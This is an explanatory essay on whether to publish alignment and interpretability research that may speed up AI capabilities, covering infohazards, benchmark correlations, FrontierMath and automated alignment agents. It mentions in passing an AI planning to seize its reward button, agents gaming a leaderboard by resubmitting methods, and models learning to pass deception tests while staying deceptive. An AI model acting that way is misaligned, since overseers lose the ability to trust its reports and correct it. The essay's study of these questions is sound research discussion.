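# Whether to publish alignment and interpretability research that could speed up AI capabilities

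## The worry and the terms used to discuss it

Alignment researchers try to make AI systems pursue what their developers or users intend, and some worry that their findings also help others build more powerful AI sooner. In 2022, interpretability researchers at the AI company Anthropic described "induction heads", parts of a language model that search the preceding text for an earlier occurrence of the current word and predict that whatever followed it then will follow again. That December, a different group introduced H3, a new design for language models, and credited the induction heads work as an inspiration.

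*Interpretability Externalities Case Study*, a post on LessWrong, a web forum about reasoning and AI risk, discussed the episode as a real example of a concern its author had known mostly in theory. H3 is attractive because it needs much less computation for long inputs. Its computation grows as *n* log *n*, where *n* is the input's length, while computation in the attention mechanism that most language models use grows as *n*². Commenters doubted that gains of this kind had lasted in larger models, and one thought the paper shouldn't change anyone's mind much in either direction.

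The worry is that a safety result that speeds up AI capabilities may do net harm, even if it also brings alignment closer. The argument is that an AI system much more capable than people would be dangerous unless someone had worked out how to align it. Nobody has, and the work will take years. A result that helps someone build such a system earlier leaves less time for that work.

If *T* is the number of years until somebody builds an AI powerful enough to be dangerous, and *A* is the number of years still needed to solve alignment, then alignment will be solved in time only if *A* is smaller than *T*. The margin to protect is therefore *T* − *A*. A result that shortens *A* by *a* years and *T* by *c* years changes this margin by *a* − *c*, so it does net harm whenever *c* is larger than *a*.

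The most worried people in the debate seldom accept the reply that a given result helps alignment more than it helps capabilities. The quantity *a* is measured in calendar years, and saving researchers' labour does not reliably save calendar time. Some alignment work can be divided among any number of people, but other parts, such as finding the right concepts, have to happen in sequence. A result could save a hundred researchers a year's work each without reducing *A*, and still take months off *T*.

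People also dispute how much those months matter. One reader, replying to the LessWrong post *A note about differential technological development*, argued that nearly every action affects when powerful AI arrives, and that other effects, such as those on the attitudes of the people who will develop AI, often far outweigh this one. The reader cared more about the time between the first rough understanding of how to reach general AI and the arrival of strong superintelligence, and guessed that each doubling of that time could be worth roughly 0.5 to 1 per cent of the future.

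### The vocabulary

*Capabilities* are what an AI system can do. The word also covers research that lets systems do more, or do it more cheaply. *X-Risk Analysis for AI Research* (Hendrycks and Mazeika, 2022) uses "general capabilities" for things like accuracy on typical tasks, decision-making in typical environments and reasoning about typical problems. The word "typical" matters because a theorem shows that no method can do better on every mathematically definable task. The paper treats *alignment* as one branch of safety research, alongside robustness to attacks and unusual situations, monitoring for misuse and hidden behaviour, and work on the institutions around the system. In arguments about publication, people often use "safety" and "alignment" interchangeably.

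A *capabilities externality* is an unintended speed-up of capabilities caused by safety research. Hendrycks and Mazeika explain it with three models. A researcher starts with model A and wants to improve its score on some measure of safety. Model B improves only on that measure, while model C also becomes more capable in general, and this additional gain is the externality. They do not call the gain bad in itself, since a more intelligent system can avoid some failures, though it can also do more damage. In one of their examples, a model can become more truthful by becoming more honest or better at judging its own certainty, but also by getting more answers right, which capabilities researchers want too.

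The dispute is mostly about two kinds of research. Mechanistic interpretability, the subject of *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability* (2025), is the study of which computations inside a neural network produce its behaviour. Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) trains a model using a reward learned from people's judgements of its outputs. Hendrycks and Mazeika count RLHF among the safety methods with predictable externalities, at least when the judgements concern everyday tasks such as summarising or writing code, because users prefer smarter models.

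*Differential progress* means advancing protective technology relative to dangerous technology. *Notes on Differential Technological Development* (Nielsen, 2024) traces the phrase in its title to *Existential Risks*, a 2002 paper by the philosopher Nick Bostrom. Bostrom also proposed a rule of thumb for moral action in that paper, which is to maximise the probability of an outcome that avoids existential disaster, meaning the extinction of humanity or the permanent loss of its potential. Someone who follows this rule does not object to powerful technology as such, but cares a good deal about which technology comes first.

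Research can have a capabilities externality and still be differential progress if it advances safety more than capabilities. Who did the research is weak evidence of whether it does. *Safetywashing* (2024), a paper on whether safety benchmarks measure safety, describes how people label work as safety research by default when a safety team or a famous safety researcher releases it, whether or not it makes "differential safety progress".

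The *counterfactual effect* of a piece of work is the difference it makes compared with what would have happened without it. If three other groups would have found the same trick within six months, publishing it brings powerful AI forward by six months at most. People tend to forget that the same discount applies to the benefit for alignment. Nonlinear, an incubator for long-term future projects, summarised a body of writing on dangerous information that uses a closely related term, "counterfactual rarity", for how many others already know something or soon will. Rarity depends on how much specialist knowledge the finding takes, how counterintuitive it is and what incentive others have to look for it. The summary's advice for information that could have large effects is to control the information itself if it is rare, and to control what people do with it if it is not.

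### Two meanings of "infohazard"

People use "infohazard" both for information that harms the person who learns it and for information that harms everyone if it spreads. *Information Hazards* (Bostrom, 2011), the source of the term, covers both uses by defining an information hazard as a risk that comes from the actual or possible spread of true information that may do harm or enable someone to do it. Bostrom catalogued these hazards but declined to estimate how common the harms are or to weigh them against the benefits of knowledge.

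The catalogue sorts hazards partly by how information travels. The genome of a lethal pathogen is a *data hazard*. An *idea hazard* can arise without such detail, as when somebody shows that a nuclear bomb is possible and others learn that an effort to build one can succeed. An *attention hazard* arises when someone points to a potent idea that is already public. Clumsy suppression can also draw attention to an idea, because an adversary may infer that a secret is worth having.

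Bostrom also sorts the hazards by the harm they do. The type closest to this debate is the *development hazard*, in which progress in a field of knowledge gives people new technological or economic powers, and bad consequences follow without any particular enemy or rival being involved. His example is basic physics research on quanta and particles, which laid the groundwork for the Manhattan Project. He also lists an "artificial intelligence hazard", but it concerns the danger from a program's own cognitive sophistication, so a paper that helps someone build such a program belongs under development hazard.

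In July 2022, Eliezer Yudkowsky, a founder of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), objected to using "infohazard" for two very different kinds of information. In *Don't use 'infohazard' for collectively destructive info*, he wanted to reserve the word for information that people would rather not hear for their own sake, such as spoilers. His contrasting example was a cheap way to make nuclear weapons from household materials. Knowing the method would do the average person no direct harm and might even be profitable, but society would prefer that nobody knew it. He feared that the "strange and mystical" associations of the first sense would carry over to the second, which is a mundane matter of side effects on others. For the second sense he considered "sociohazard", then preferred a reader's suggestion, "outfohazard", and finally settled on *exfohazard*.

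A warning label works for a spoiler because people have good reason to avoid it. With an exfohazard, the people who most want the information are often the ones who should not have it, and a label would only help them find it. Alignment results that might speed up capabilities are exfohazards, if they are hazards at all.

Yudkowsky's usage caught on only in part. One reply to his post defended Bostrom's broad sense, arguing that people in biodefence use it, and recalled an earlier proposal to use "cognitohazard" for information that harms the knower. LessWrong's index of posts on *Information Hazards* shows that both "infohazard" and "exfohazard" remained in use. The AI company Conjecture published an "Internal Infohazard Policy" two weeks after Yudkowsky's post, Thane Ruthenis wrote about "exfohazards" in December 2022 and again a year later, and an explainer from February 2025 has both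 words in its title.

### Who argues about this

Most of the argument has taken place on LessWrong and its sister site, the Alignment Forum, which hosts more technical alignment work. MIRI, a nonprofit in Berkeley, California, is among the more cautious organizations. Conjecture, a London company that members of EleutherAI helped found in 2022, also chose to be careful about publishing, although EleutherAI is a research group best known for training language models and releasing them for free. The safety teams at the large laboratories are in an awkward position because they publish a great deal and their employers sell AI. Readers of *Should we publish mechanistic interpretability research* argued over whether to judge Anthropic's interpretability team by its own aims or by the incentives of the company around it.

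Many academics start from a very different premise. *Assessing skeptical views of interpretability research*, an essay on a Stanford University site, urges the field to look for methods with a clear path from analysing models to improving them. The essay treats improving models as the purpose of the work, while discussions on the Alignment Forum treat it as an externality.

The dispute became a matter of policy in 2018, when MIRI decided to keep its results private by default. In September 2020 Vanessa Kosoy, an alignment theorist, called on LessWrong for a policy on AI infohazards. Yudkowsky posted on the subject on July 15, 2022, John Wentworth posted principles of privacy for alignment research on July 27, and Conjecture published its policy, with rules for secret and private projects, on July 29. OpenAI released ChatGPT that November, and its success set off arguments over whether RLHF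 research had hastened powerful AI. H3 followed in December and prompted the same arguments about interpretability research. One commenter recalled that concern about H3 on Twitter was among the reasons for writing *Should we publish mechanistic interpretability research*. In May 2023 Charlie Steiner offered background for reasoning about dual-use alignment research. *Safetywashing*, in July 2024, examined whether safety scores rise simply because models become more capable. Much interpretability research stayed public. Sharkey, Chughtai and colleagues, including people from Anthropic, Google DeepMind, EleutherAI, MIT and Harvard, posted *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability* in January 2025, and a journal published it that September.

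### Three separate decisions

People arguing about "publishing" often conflate the choices to do a piece of research, to release it and to promote it.

Doing the research creates a risk even if nobody means to share the results, because results leak. Bostrom suggests that the United States might do well not to pursue electromagnetic-pulse weapons aggressively, because it depends unusually heavily on electronics and its adversaries would gain more from the weapons' existence than it would. Some interpretability researchers think the choice of project matters far more than any publication rule, and that a result too harmful to publish was usually not worth pursuing. That advice works only if safer projects are enough to solve alignment. A commenter on *Should we publish mechanistic interpretability research* doubted this, expecting that anyone who solves alignment will have worked out most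 of what goes into strong AI along the way. If so, researchers can't avoid the risky research without giving up on alignment, and they have to be cautious at a later stage instead.

Nonlinear's summary lists several options between developing an idea openly and dropping it, including finishing the work without sharing it yet, sharing only part of it, and sharing it with selected people. It also quotes the point that a secret is easy to disclose later but very hard to take back once disclosed. This favours waiting when a researcher is unsure, though it doesn't indicate how long to wait.

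Promoting a paper can add to the risk even when the information is already public, because of what Bostrom calls an attention hazard. The same paper may have quite different effects if it circulates through every large laboratory than if only forty specialists read it. One commenter on the same post opposed publishing interpretability work to win prestige for the field, because people who work on capabilities would give the most prestige to whatever helped them most. Another, who supervises students at the University of Melbourne, wanted to recruit academics aggressively. He expected them to drift towards dual-use topics, but thought this was better than the ordinary capabilities work they would otherwise publish.

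## How to judge whether a safety result also advances capabilities

Whether research is worth doing, releasing or promoting depends partly on how much it would advance capabilities. Some people judge this by the researcher's intent. Others weigh the likely safety gain against the likely capabilities gain, and a few have tried to measure how much the two overlap.

### Intent

The argument from intent is that people rarely advance capabilities by accident. A commenter on *Should we publish mechanistic interpretability research* argued that researchers who have decided not to work specifically towards capabilities probably needn't worry in advance about side effects. Making neural networks learn better is hard and many people are already trying, so someone with a different goal is unlikely to find an improvement that the others have missed. The commenter made an exception for specific fears.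 A physicist who sees that nuclear fission could produce a bomb should perhaps keep quiet, but withholding physics in general because it might somehow lead to a bomb would achieve almost nothing.

Another commenter replied that the scientists who worked on fission hadn't been working on weapons either, and mentioned Gwern, a pseudonymous writer who doesn't seem to aim at advancing capabilities but whom a number of deep learning researchers cite as an influence. The first commenter doubted that Gwern accounted for even 0.1 per cent of the variation in capabilities. The second answered that almost no individual does, but that publication norms across a whole field might change the speed of capabilities progress by around 10 per cent. Both could be right, since the first claim is about one person's effect and the second is about the effect of norms that many people follow.

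Charlie Steiner's *Some background for reasoning about dual-use alignment research* (2023) replies in more detail that an alignment researcher's side effects can matter even though, by his rough count, 300,000 people were working on AI and only 300 on alignment. His example is someone who works on robustness, meaning a system's ability to cope with unusual inputs, as a step towards alignment. ICML, a large machine learning conference, had only about 50 papers on robustness in deep learning in 2022, so one good paper is about a fiftieth of the subfield. Many of the others were tricks for protecting current products, whereas alignment researchers choose problems that matter for superintelligent AI, so Steiner guessed that effectively about ten people were working on that sort of robustness.

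That number is only a guess, but the reasoning behind it weakens the argument from intent. Alignment researchers may not be trying to speed up AI, but they do look for things that will matter in very powerful systems, and so will some of their readers. *Safety isn't safety without a social model* makes the related point that even with a technical advance in alignment, it matters who receives the idea and what they choose to do with it. The researchers who described induction heads weren't designing a new kind of language model, but the H3 group was. We can therefore infer something from an author's intent about what the author will find, but very little about what readers will do with it.

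### Net effect

Hendrycks and Mazeika ask whether a result improves safety more than general progress in capabilities would have anyway. They suggest that researchers measure a method's effect on a safety goal and, separately, its effect on measures that track general capabilities, such as accuracy on ImageNet, a standard test of image recognition. A method passes if it improves safety relative to capabilities. More cautious researchers can apply a stricter standard and look for methods that leave capabilities roughly unchanged.

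Their example is anomaly detection, in which a model has to notice inputs unlike those it was trained on. They plotted image models by accuracy and by skill at detecting anomalies, and found that more accurate models tended to detect anomalies better. A method that only moves a model along this trend makes it no safer than it would have become by default. But the plot also showed that anomaly detection can improve without a substantial gain in accuracy, and work that achieves this passes their test.

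One objection is that some safety problems only appear in capable systems, so safety researchers have to help build them. Hendrycks and Mazeika answer that many neglected problems don't require this, and that safety researchers can wait for everyone else to supply the capabilities. This is sensible, but it also weakens the worry that safety research will speed up capabilities. If everyone else would supply them soon anyway, a safety researcher who supplies some by accident hasn't changed much.

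Judging a result by its net effect avoids arguments over whether to call it safety or capabilities work. *Dual-Useness is a Ratio* treats RLHF as both an alignment technique and a capabilities technique, and argues that the real disagreement is over how much of each it provides. But the two effects are hard to measure in a common unit. A five-point gain in anomaly detection and a two-point gain in image recognition don't form a meaningful ratio, and neither can be converted into the years that a result takes off the time to solve alignment or the time to dangerous AI. The experiment can show that one method has a smaller side effect than another on the chosen metrics, but not that the benefit is worth the side effect.

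Steiner compares the question to a strategy game. Players unlock technologies, each of which makes later ones easier to reach, and some of the later ones are forms of superintelligent AI, either safe (yellow) or unsafe (red). Some players want knowledge, some want profit, and some want any superintelligence as soon as possible. The hastiest will start building whichever kind is unlocked first. A technology is good if unlocking it for free would improve the chance of reaching yellow before red, given the state of the game and how everyone else plays. The same result could therefore be good at one time and bad at another, so nobody can judge it without considering the circumstances.

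Steiner distinguishes work on alignment itself from work on something that alignment needs. People want RLHF for much the same reason its inventors did, to get complicated human preferences into an AI. He finds this fairly reassuring, because a method good enough to make a dangerous system feasible should also be good enough to help with a safe one. He still sees a risk that RLHF makes large models more profitable before anyone knows how to build them safely. For instance, an AI that learns from a reward button is useful while it isn't smart enough to do anything except the task, but a much smarter one would plan to take control of the button.

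Steiner is less worried about alignment research making existing products 5 per cent better than about it unlocking an entirely new capability. For example, alignment needs robustness research, but other people can use that research to make AI work in new domains while ignoring the rest of the alignment plan.

Judging by intent and judging by net effect can lead to opposite conclusions. *Differential acceleration of alignment relevant capabilities* proposes to improve language models' conceptual reasoning, roughly their reasoning about questions where nobody has access to the right answer, as in philosophy. The proposal aims to make models more capable, so it fails on intent. It could still pass on net effect if, as its proponents believe, this kind of reasoning helps safety research more than capabilities research. But that is a forecast, and people who disagree about it have little except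 intuition to base their views on.

### What *Safetywashing* measured

In *Safetywashing*, Richard Ren and colleagues at the Center for AI Safety and several universities set out to replace such intuitions with data on how closely models' safety scores correlate with their capabilities.

They began with 26 chat models and twelve benchmarks of ordinary ability, including school mathematics, medical exam questions and common sense. The results form a table *B*, with a row for each model and a column for each benchmark. They rescaled every column to have a mean of 0 and a variance of 1, so that no benchmark counted for more just because its scores were more spread out. Then they used principal component analysis, a technique that finds the weighted combination of columns along which the models differ most. If *PC*₁ is the list of weights, the capabilities score of model *i* is

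capabilities score of *i* = (*B* · *PC*₁)ᵢ

This single score accounted for 70.8 per cent of the variation among the chat models. Mixtral 8x22B had the highest score the paper lists, 4.85. Llama-2 7B scored −1.86, and the tiny Qwen-1.5 0.5B scored −7.56.

Next they ran the same models on the safety benchmarks, scored so that higher meant safer, and calculated each benchmark's Spearman correlation with the capabilities score. Spearman correlation compares two rankings, and is 1 when the order is identical and −1 when it is reversed. They counted anything below 0.4 as low. For comparison, the capabilities benchmarks had an average correlation of 0.675 with one another, and scores on the mathematics sections of the SAT and ACT, two American college entrance exams, have a correlation of 0.815.

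| Benchmark | What a high score means | Correlation with capabilities |
|---|---|---|
| QuALITY | Understands long passages | 0.888 |
| ETHICS | Recognises everyday moral norms | 0.822 |
| ANLI | Answers language questions chosen to fool older models | 0.815 |
| TruthfulQA | Avoids common misconceptions | 0.812 |
| MT-Bench | Gives good answers in conversation | 0.787 |
| GPQA | Answers graduate-level science questions | 0.777 |
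| Discrim-Eval | Treats demographic groups alike in decisions | 0.332 |
| GCG | Resists automatically generated jailbreaks | −0.284 |
| MACHIAVELLI | Avoids harm and power-seeking in text games | −0.499 |
| Sycophancy | Doesn't just repeat the user's preferred answer | −0.668 |
| WMDP (biosecurity) | Lacks knowledge useful for biological weapons | −0.875 |

About half of the safety benchmarks correlated strongly with capabilities. Correlations with training compute were similar. A benchmark's correlation was hard to guess from its subject. For example, ANLI and GCG both test how a model handles hostile inputs, but one correlated positively with capabilities and the other negatively.

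The choice of formula can matter just as much. The study found this for calibration, which is how closely a model's confidence matches how often it is right. The Brier score, a common measure of calibration, had a correlation of 0.955 with accuracy, while RMS calibration error had a correlation of only 0.201. The Brier score tracks accuracy because it is the sum of two terms, and only the first measures calibration. If a model is right with probability *p* when its stated confidence is *c*, the terms are the averages of (*p* − *c*)² and *p*(1 − *p*). Suppose one model is always 60 per cent confident and right 60 per cent of the time, and another is always 95 per cent confident and right 95 per cent of the time. Both are perfectly calibrated, so the first term is zero. But the second term is 0.24 for the first model and 0.0475 for the second, so the more accurate model gets a much better (lower)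 Brier score without being better calibrated.

### What a high correlation shows

When the correlation is high, a developer can probably raise the safety score by training a bigger model, and could then advertise the gain as progress on safety. If the benchmark measures the property people care about, that property will probably improve without much help from safety researchers. They might do better to work on a problem that persists or gets worse as models improve, such as sycophancy.

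A high correlation between safety and capabilities scores does not show that a method for raising the safety score also raises capabilities. The study compared different models, not the same model before and after a particular piece of research. Similarly, children with bigger feet read better because they are older, but reading lessons don't make their feet grow. A low correlation doesn't guarantee that safety research won't advance capabilities either, because someone working on jailbreaks could still discover a better way to train models.

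The study also has no figure for interpretability, because it left out transparency research, which had no well-established benchmarks. Its data is more relevant to RLHF because, besides MT-Bench, it included Chatbot Arena, where people vote for whichever of two answers they prefer. Chatbot Arena scores had a correlation of 0.621 with capabilities. This supports the view that training a model to please people overlaps heavily with making it more capable, but it doesn't show how much any particular RLHF paper contributed to capabilities.

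*Safetywashing* appeared in 2024 in the datasets and benchmarks track of NeurIPS, a major machine learning conference. One of its diagrams presents a benchmark as open to abuse when both its correlation and its slope are high. In an early criticism, posted as a comment on *The Bitter Lesson for AI Safety Research* (adamk, Ren and colleagues, 2024), nostalgebraist pointed out that the methods section of *Safetywashing* never defines "slope", and that the slope of a fitted line is an odd thing to pair with a correlation because the two are related. The slope is the ordinary correlation multiplied by the spread of the safety scores and divided by the spread of the capabilities scores, so all it adds is how much models differ on the safety benchmark. This is useful because a high rank correlation can come from models whose safety scores are almost the same.

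*Safety, or Just Capability?* (2026), an audit of safety benchmarks for AI agents, raises more serious doubts with newer models. It found a correlation of −0.45 between capability and its misalignment measure across 21 models. Adding 19 more models weakened the correlation to −0.16, although the uncertainty was wide enough that the two figures may not really differ. Among just the first six added models, the correlation was +0.54. Within individual organisations, the correlations varied in sign and averaged close to zero. So some of the apparent effect of capability may be due to differences between companies, which choose how much safety training to do as well as how large a model to build. In the audit's jailbreak test, 11 of 22 models refused every request, so the test could not rank those 11 against one another.

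*What AI Benchmarks Actually Measure* (2026) found that, across 56 benchmarks and 53 models, benchmarks meant to test different abilities, such as knowledge and reasoning, correlated as strongly as benchmarks meant to test the same one. This is consistent with a single general factor. But if nearly all benchmarks correlate with each other, a correlation of 0.8 between a safety benchmark and capabilities is weaker evidence that the safety benchmark measures only capabilities.

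A correlation from 2024 is therefore reasonable grounds for caution about a benchmark, but a poor way to judge a piece of research. Hendrycks and Mazeika's simpler comparison, which involves applying the method to a model and seeing how its safety and capabilities change, is better for judging research. Even this comparison only captures effects on the model in the experiment, and misses whatever other people go on to build from the research.

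### A benchmark that developers can train towards

FrontierMath is a set of several hundred unpublished mathematics problems, many of which would take a specialist hours or days. Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI progress, released it in November 2024, when the best models could solve fewer than 2 per cent. A sudden jump in scores on a test this hard could serve as a warning that models had gained powerful reasoning abilities, some of which might be dangerous in other fields. But problems like these are also good training material, because a computer can check the answers. A developer can also benefit without training on them, by trying several methods and keeping whichever scores best.

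In December 2024 OpenAI announced that its o3 model had solved about 25 per cent of the benchmark's problems, and it emerged then that OpenAI had funded the benchmark. Some of the mathematicians who wrote the problems hadn't known about the funding. Tamay Besiroglu, Epoch's associate director, said the following month that a contract had prevented Epoch from disclosing the partnership until around the launch of o3, and that Epoch should have been more open with its contributors. OpenAI had access to a large share of the problems and solutions, apart from a held-out set, and had agreed verbally not to train on them.

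The net effect of FrontierMath on capabilities depends mostly on who has the problems and what they use them for. Intent doesn't settle the question, because Epoch wanted to measure AI progress while its funder wanted to build more capable models. Correlation with capabilities doesn't settle it either, because FrontierMath is openly a capabilities test and would correlate with them however it was used. If OpenAI kept its promise, the public got an early warning and OpenAI got a good way to measure its models, which still gives some help to a company building stronger ones.

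Benchmarks built for safety research can also become measures of capability. GPQA was meant to support experiments on how human experts could get truthful answers from AI systems that know more than they do. *Safetywashing* found that it tracked capabilities, and two years later *Safety, or Just Capability?* used it as one of its measures of capability. *Should we publish mechanistic interpretability research* describes a different danger. If developers train against published tests for deception, their models may learn to pass those tests while remaining deceptive in ways that nobody thought to test for, so the post recommends keeping some tests in reserve.

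### An AI agent that does alignment research

An automated researcher might itself advance capabilities more than any result it produces. In *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures*, Chen, Wen and Kirchner (2026) built such agents from Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.8 and gave them ten problems, including deception, sycophancy and jailbreaks. For each problem, four agents surveyed the literature, then five others worked in parallel for up to 48 hours. The five proposed training methods, tried them on small open models for about 30 minutes per attempt, and shared the results on a forum and leaderboard.

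An agent's score on each benchmark was the share of the possible improvement that its method achieved:

(new score − original score) / (perfect score − original score)

A model that went from 0.4 to 0.7 on a scale ending at 1 would have closed half the gap. The overall score was the geometric mean across three to five benchmarks, and it was zero if any one of them did not improve.

On all ten problems, the agents' best method beat the untrained model on another benchmark, which the agents had never seen. The improvements also carried over to models up to 4.7 times larger. On the seven problems for which experienced safety researchers submitted ideas, the agents took an average of 6.4 hours to beat the best human method. The comparison favored the agents, because the 28 researchers couldn't revise their ideas after seeing results, and each of the agents' winning scores was the best of roughly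 150. An agent cost about $4 an hour and a human researcher $150. Monitors caught cheating in 39 of 1,601 attempts, most often an agent resubmitting the same method to get a higher score by chance.

In a smaller trial, Claude Sonnet 5 spent about 60 hours creating training data for an early version of the more capable Opus 4.8. Training on only about 2,400 examples raised the early version's alignment score to 65 per cent, close to the released model's 72 per cent.

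Chen and colleagues checked whether each method reduced the model's capabilities, but not whether it improved them. They rejected a method if it clearly made the model worse at general knowledge, mathematics or following instructions. A method that made the model better at these things would have passed, although Hendrycks and Mazeika want researchers to report such improvements as an externality. The check is a reasonable way to keep the model useful, but it can't show that the work favours safety.

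The larger question is whether the agents could also do capabilities research. They read papers, propose a training method, run it and keep what scores best, and much capabilities research works the same way. The code is public, so somebody could replace the sycophancy benchmarks with mathematics benchmarks and leave most of the system unchanged. The paper did not test the agents on capabilities research, so there is no measurement of whether they are better at alignment research.

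There is some reason to expect the opposite. The agents need a score they can get quickly, and Chen and colleagues themselves warn that alignment may improve more slowly than capabilities, where feedback is easier to get. *Automated alignment is harder than you think* (2026) argues that important parts of alignment research are vague and hard to supervise, so automated work could look convincing but contain serious errors that neither people nor agents notice. If so, these agents will help most with the parts of alignment that most resemble capabilities research. On the other hand, AI companies have strong commercial reasons to automate their capabilities research and would probably build similar systems without this paper. The paper could then add little to capabilities progress, while alignment researchers, who are few, would gain a lot of cheap labour.

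### Why a harmless record proves little

All of these ways of judging research become less reliable if a few findings have most of the effect, as *Should we publish mechanistic interpretability research* argues they do. Most insights lead to no major advance in alignment or capabilities, but the paper that introduced the transformer, the design behind most current language models, probably changed the whole field. A researcher who has published five minor results without causing harm therefore shouldn't conclude that a major one will be harmless too.

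The five results are weak evidence about how often safety papers greatly advance capabilities. If one paper in a hundred does, five in a row will be harmless about 95 per cent of the time. If one in a thousand does, the figure is 99.5 per cent. These probabilities are so close that five harmless papers barely help to distinguish the two rates. Even fifty papers would all be harmless 61 per cent of the time at the higher rate.

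The average effect of publishing can hide large differences between papers. If one paper in a hundred brings powerful AI forward by six months and the rest have no effect, the average is less than two days per paper, which might seem acceptable given the benefits of publishing. But a researcher who could recognise the one harmful paper and hold it back would avoid the whole six months while still publishing the other ninety-nine.

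The benefits may be just as uneven, since the paper worth worrying about could also be the one that alignment most needs. Some interpretability researchers expect that the more useful a paper is for alignment, the more useful it will be for capabilities. It is also unclear when to count a paper as harmless. One commenter on the post expected that it would often take years after publication to learn which insights had favoured capabilities, because the field would first have to work out everything it could do with them.

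## The argument that interpretability research advances capabilities

The case against publishing interpretability research freely has four premises:

1. Understanding a system makes it easier to improve.
2. Capabilities gains are easier to find than safety gains, and better rewarded.
3. The better an interpretability tool is for alignment, the more it helps capabilities.
4. Publication carries the insight to people who will use it to build more capable AI.

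Marius Hobbhahn and Lawrence Chan discussed most of this in *Should we publish mechanistic interpretability research* (2023). They concluded that the answer varies from case to case, depending on how much the work helps alignment and how much it could help capabilities. They also asked other researchers, who disagreed sharply, and printed their replies.

### Understanding a system makes it easier to improve

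Hobbhahn and Chan expect that understanding neural networks better will help people improve them, much as learning more biology improved medicine. They name three paths from interpretability to capabilities. An attempt to make a network more interpretable might directly make it more capable. A finding about how networks work might give someone else the idea for a better design, as induction heads did for H3. Interpretability tools might also speed up ordinary capabilities work. An engineer who could look inside a model to see whether it had learned a concept would need less time for each round of fine-tuning and could try more variations.

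There was little evidence for these paths in 2023. Hobbhahn and Chan knew of no attempt to make networks more interpretable that had made them more capable or efficient. The closest example was SoLU, a change to the units inside a language model that made the model somewhat easier to interpret with almost no loss in performance. For the second path, they cited two capabilities papers whose authors confirmed that induction heads had been a core motivation. They gave no case of the third, which would also be the hardest to document because a company that debugs its models faster has little reason to announce it.

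They conceded that, apart from those two papers, interpreting particular networks had produced very few capability gains that wouldn't have happened anyway. Most advances had come from high-level ideas combined with trial and error, with little help from detailed understanding.

Stephen Casper, a researcher at MIT, went further in his reply, saying that many methods that make networks more interpretable also make them worse at their task. His examples include compressing a network, dividing it into modules, and forcing its information through a narrow bottleneck. He allowed for exceptions, such as tools for editing models, but thought the more interpretable model was less capable in most existing cases. He argued that publishing may be especially important when there is such a trade-off. Casper's point is a good answer to the first path but doesn't address the second, since the induction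 heads researchers only described what ordinary models already did.

Support for the first premise depends partly on what counts as interpretability. *Assessing skeptical views of interpretability research* credits sustained study of attention mechanisms with many fundamental improvements to models. This work included research on "attention sinks", positions in the text that absorb much of a model's attention but have little to do with the text's meaning. The essay counts these analyses as interpretability, though it admits that they may be informal, mixed with intuition and experiment, and less structured than is typical of the field. The premise has a good deal of evidence under that definition, but had two papers under the narrower one that Hobbhahn and Chan used. The narrower definition is probably better for judging whether a safety team's work is risky, because capabilities researchers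 would have studied attention sinks anyway.

Even if interpretability research makes AI more capable, it might still be better than the alternative. Suppose somebody works out *superposition*, the way a network packs more concepts into its neurons than it has neurons, and the discovery leads to a language model design that is both cheaper to run and easier to interpret. Hobbhahn and Chan thought this might be preferable to reaching the same capabilities through scale and guesswork, but they expected other people to quickly modify the new design by trial and error and make it harder to interpret again. A commenter added that someone can build a general AI out of well-understood components and still not understand the AI.

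### Capabilities gains are easier to find and better rewarded

The second premise is necessary because a side effect on capabilities does no net harm if the benefit to safety is larger. James Payor, one of the most worried commenters on the post, argued that improving neural networks has so far been easier than understanding them, and that far more people, attention and incentives are directed at improving them. He thought Anthropic's research on transformer circuits, including the induction heads work, was great but that publishing it had probably been quite harmful. When someone suggested that such work would draw many researchers into interpretability, he answered that it also draws people into designing new architectures, and cited Hyena, a successor to H3.

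Payor also described a pattern in which interpretability research creates "slack" and capabilities research uses it up. Researchers come to understand a network a bit better, then someone uses what they learned to scale it up or design a better one, and the new network is more complicated than the old one. He admitted that his examples weren't great. If the pattern is real, though, the number of insights would be a misleading measure of progress, because researchers could learn more every year while understanding the same share of the newest model, or a smaller one.

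Nate Soares of MIRI, who posts as So8res, also warned that interpretability research could accidentally lead to serious capabilities improvements before it saves anyone, and that researchers would need to start working privately before that happens.

In reply to the second premise, a commenter drew the opposite conclusion from the same imbalance in numbers. The commenter argued that because far fewer people work on interpretability than on capabilities, publishing an interpretability result should help interpretability far more in relative terms. For example, if there are 100 interpretability researchers and 10,000 capabilities researchers, a finding that saves each field ten person-years would save interpretability a tenth of a year's work and capabilities a thousandth of a year's.

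This reasoning holds for findings that save a fixed amount of labour, such as a dataset or a debugged piece of code, but not for findings that make everyone more productive. Hobbhahn and Chan mention the possibility that a discovery about superposition could cut the computing power language models need by a factor of ten. Every capabilities researcher would then benefit at once, and the effect would be larger if there were more of them.

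Sceptics conclude from the history of trial and error that capabilities researchers don't need interpretability. Lucius Bushnaq, an interpretability researcher who contributed one of the signed opinions, sees the same history as a reason to worry. He argued that if people found the current architectures mostly through "not-very-educated guesswork", there is little reason to think these are close to the best that existing hardware and data allow, so real understanding could lead to very large improvements. The success of guesswork is compatible with both views, because it doesn't show how much better an informed designer would do.

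### Better tools for alignment are better tools for capabilities

Hobbhahn and Chan think interpretability's effect on capabilities is probably proportional to its usefulness for alignment. If so, the field may have been harmless so far only because its tools were not yet useful for anything.

Bushnaq gave the most concrete version of this argument. He thought that proper alignment, including detecting deception, would take massively more understanding than anyone had. As a rough guide, researchers would probably have to understand language models well enough to write one by hand in C, without any numerical optimisation, that performs about as well as GPT-2, a model OpenAI released in 2019. Normally, a training process produces the rules a language model follows by adjusting the model's internal numbers until its predictions are good. Someone who could write the rules directly would know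 what the training process had been finding, and Bushnaq expected this level of insight to carry a high risk of massive capability improvements. A commenter set the same standard using AlphaGo, DeepMind's Go-playing program, and said that tools falling far short of that standard are probably quite safe but also don't help much with alignment.

Proportionality by itself doesn't make interpretability harmful. Recall that a result which takes *a* years off the time to solve alignment and *c* years off the time to dangerous AI changes the safety margin by *a* − *c*. If the two effects are proportional, so that *c* = *ka* for some constant *k*, the change is

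*a* − *ka* = *a*(1 − *k*)

Whether this is positive depends only on *k*. A better tool does more good if *k* is less than 1, in which case the field should hurry, and more harm if *k* is greater than 1. The third premise therefore implies that the stakes grow as the tools improve, but showing that *k* is above 1 requires something like the second premise.

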